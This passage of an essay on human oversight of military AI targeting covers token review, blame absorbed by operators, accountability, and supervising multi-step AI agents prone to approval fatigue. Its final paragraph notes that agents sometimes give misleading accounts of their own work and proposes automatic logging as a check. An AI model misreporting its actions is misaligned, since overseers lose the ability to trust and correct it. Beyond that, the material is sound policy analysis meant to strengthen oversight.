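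Green's larger objection is that the promise of human review makes it easier to adopt software that nobody should trust. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use the score unless it is allowed to change sentences, and that if it is, the judge's discretion does not make it more accurate.

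He also describes agencies that promote an algorithm as better than people, then answer criticism of its faults by saying that a person checks it. American officials have come close to doing this over Iran, praising AI's speed and answering concerns about errors by saying that humans make the decisions.

The evidence on what reviewers can do is less one-sided than Green suggests. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) calls the research mixed, and the people classifying birds improved on their AI considerably. Green himself leaves open how far better design could help. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because nobody can observe which systems a government would have bought without the promise of review. With the software that proposes 100 wrong targets in 1,000, even the weak reviewer spares 20 of them if the army would have bought the software anyway. But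 if the promise of review persuaded a doubtful legislature to pay for the software, that promise is partly responsible for the 80 the reviewer misses.

### Who takes the blame?

The person who approves a machine's output may also take the blame for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the legal and moral blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver.

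One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water drain from the reactor. The operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. Their control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full while the reactor drained. Managers had tolerated clogged filters for weeks, and one of these set off the accident. Early headlines blamed human error, and the presidential commission that identified wider problems still stressed the operators' failures.

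The officer in the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown was in a similar position. An Army board recommended reprimanding him, although the Army had designed his training and chosen the automatic mode. The analyst who accepted the drilling rig might be in a similar position too, because her name is on the approval but other people bought the classifier, decided what her screen would show and set her pace.

Elish warns about misplaced blame, but her idea does not excuse every operator. An analyst who accepted the label without looking at the video, when she had three minutes and could open it with one click, did have some control. To judge her fairly, investigators would need records of how much time she had and what evidence she could open, which would also show how much checking her superiors had made possible.

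### What people add besides accuracy

Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

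He thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions in the reports, but a person should still decide in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and behaviour to work out which. His case is weak evidence that people decide more accurately, because all his sources agreed and he was still wrong. It is better evidence that having a person decide provides accountability, since someone with the authority to order the attack knew he had to answer for it.

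People can also bring different values to a decision. In Douer and Meyer's model, an operator normally has under 10% of the influence when the machine is three times as good as she is. If her threshold for attacking differs from the machine's by more than a factor of ten, her influence rises to 40–50%. A reviewer who cares much more about killing civilians than the designers did may therefore reject many of the machine's targets, even if her eyesight is worse than its sensors. She will also let more launchers escape, so whether her review improves decisions depends on whose values the army ought to follow.

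Berger and colleagues give a more practical reason to include people: courts and employers can hold a human expert accountable but not an algorithm. That is a good reason to name a responsible person for every strike, but it doesn't show that this person should give the final approval. A commander could just as well be accountable for the pace, the target limits and the decision to use the software. The argument from context supports late review more specifically, since only someone looking at the case can notice what is unusual about it.

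### Should control come late or early?

An army that found its review to be weak could give reviewers more time and separate evidence. Late reviewers are the only people who consider a particular truck under current conditions, since everyone who acts earlier is dealing with trucks in general. However, launchers move while reviewers deliberate, and reviewers are scarce. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person, which would mean 220 to 490 additional judgments for 1,000 targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that human supervision is weakest in the conditions that make autonomy most useful, such as speed and lost communications. Commanders would therefore be most tempted to skip a slow review when it was most needed.

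Making judgments earlier, when people test systems, set target limits and authorise systems for use, avoids some of this pressure. If testers find and fix a fault, e falls for every later recommendation, including those a tired reviewer would have accepted. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, says that having a human in the loop creates a false sense of security, and puts more weight on testing, doctrine and training. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the Navy has the pilot keep his hands off the control stick because the computer sets the angle more safely than he can. The pilot monitors the launch and people remain responsible for it, but most of their control comes from work done before he gets into the aircraft.

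Green proposes a similar shift for civilian government. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Armies could adopt the evidence requirement more easily than the public review, since they keep details of their targeting secret.

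Early control depends on forecasts, though, and conditions in a valley vary much more than those of a catapult launch. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would not perform well in Russia or Germany. Limits on targets can also exclude legitimate ones. If the commander in the earlier 400-entry example ruled out farm tracks in advance, the drilling crew would be safe without any review, but the brigade could not strike 19 launchers. An analyst who spent an hour on the 20 farm trucks would probably keep nearly all of the launchers on the list and catch the error nine times in ten.

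A ban is the simplest answer where neither testing nor review can be trusted. Green wants "red lines" for uses that would be unjust even if the software were accurate, and the Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people rests partly on similar grounds. A ban doesn't depend on an estimate of c. But it can encourage token review, as Green found with laws that restrict "solely" automated decisions, because almost any human involvement takes a system outside them. If a treaty banned weapons that select people as targets, an army could add an operator who approved every selection in two seconds and claim to comply. A ban also does harm if the people who take over the decision make more mistakes than the machine would have.

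If people reduce a system's accuracy, requiring their approval may lead to more deaths. This is the main argument for accepting more autonomy where machines measurably do better. Green would leave decisions mainly to algorithms when the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. Intercepting missiles over open sea may qualify, and Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work there and at high altitude. Deciding whether a target is worth the deaths of 18 relatives would not qualify, because it needs discretion even if the software counts them accurately.

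A classifier's accuracy in war is hard to measure. An army that doesn't inspect wrecks can't know how often its classifier is right, and results from tests against last year's enemy may not hold if the enemy changes. An average can also hide a rare error that kills a hundred people. Douer and Meyer predicted that future weapons would almost certainly outperform people at telling combatants from civilians, but their model assumes a level of performance and doesn't measure it. They argue more convincingly that if such weapons arrive, armies would have to choose between full autonomy and limits on the technology, because the compromise of keeping a person in the loop might satisfy regulators without affecting the results.

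### Many steps between approvals

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make the choice harder. Suppose a commander tells an agent to find launchers in the valley and prepare strikes. It might choose which images to open, query several databases, set aside a report that conflicts with the others, pick a weapon and write the summary that the analyst sees. If the agent takes 50 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, about 40% of its proposals will contain at least one faulty step, assuming errors are independent and the agent doesn't correct them.

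Requiring approval at every step would not help much. Forty targets with 50 steps each would need 2,000 approvals, which would take more than 11 hours at 20 seconds each. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they are approving. Even experienced programmers tend to assume that an agent will do what its plan says.

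Mitchell and colleagues argue that checking only the final output misses too many errors and that testers can't anticipate every sequence of actions. They therefore want people to supervise agents as they work, but warn that long use of such systems weakens the attention and skill that supervision requires. They recommend pauses at important points, screens that help people catch up on what the agent has done, staff rotation, and practice that preserves expertise. These measures would protect the supervisor's judgment, but each would sacrifice some of the speed that an army would buy the agent for.

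Earlier limits are probably more useful for agents than for a classifier, because an army can restrict what an agent can do. It could let the agent search and summarise but not change the target database or issue orders. It could also have the software automatically record every source the agent opened or set aside, since agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own work. The analyst could then start with the discarded report instead of the summary.
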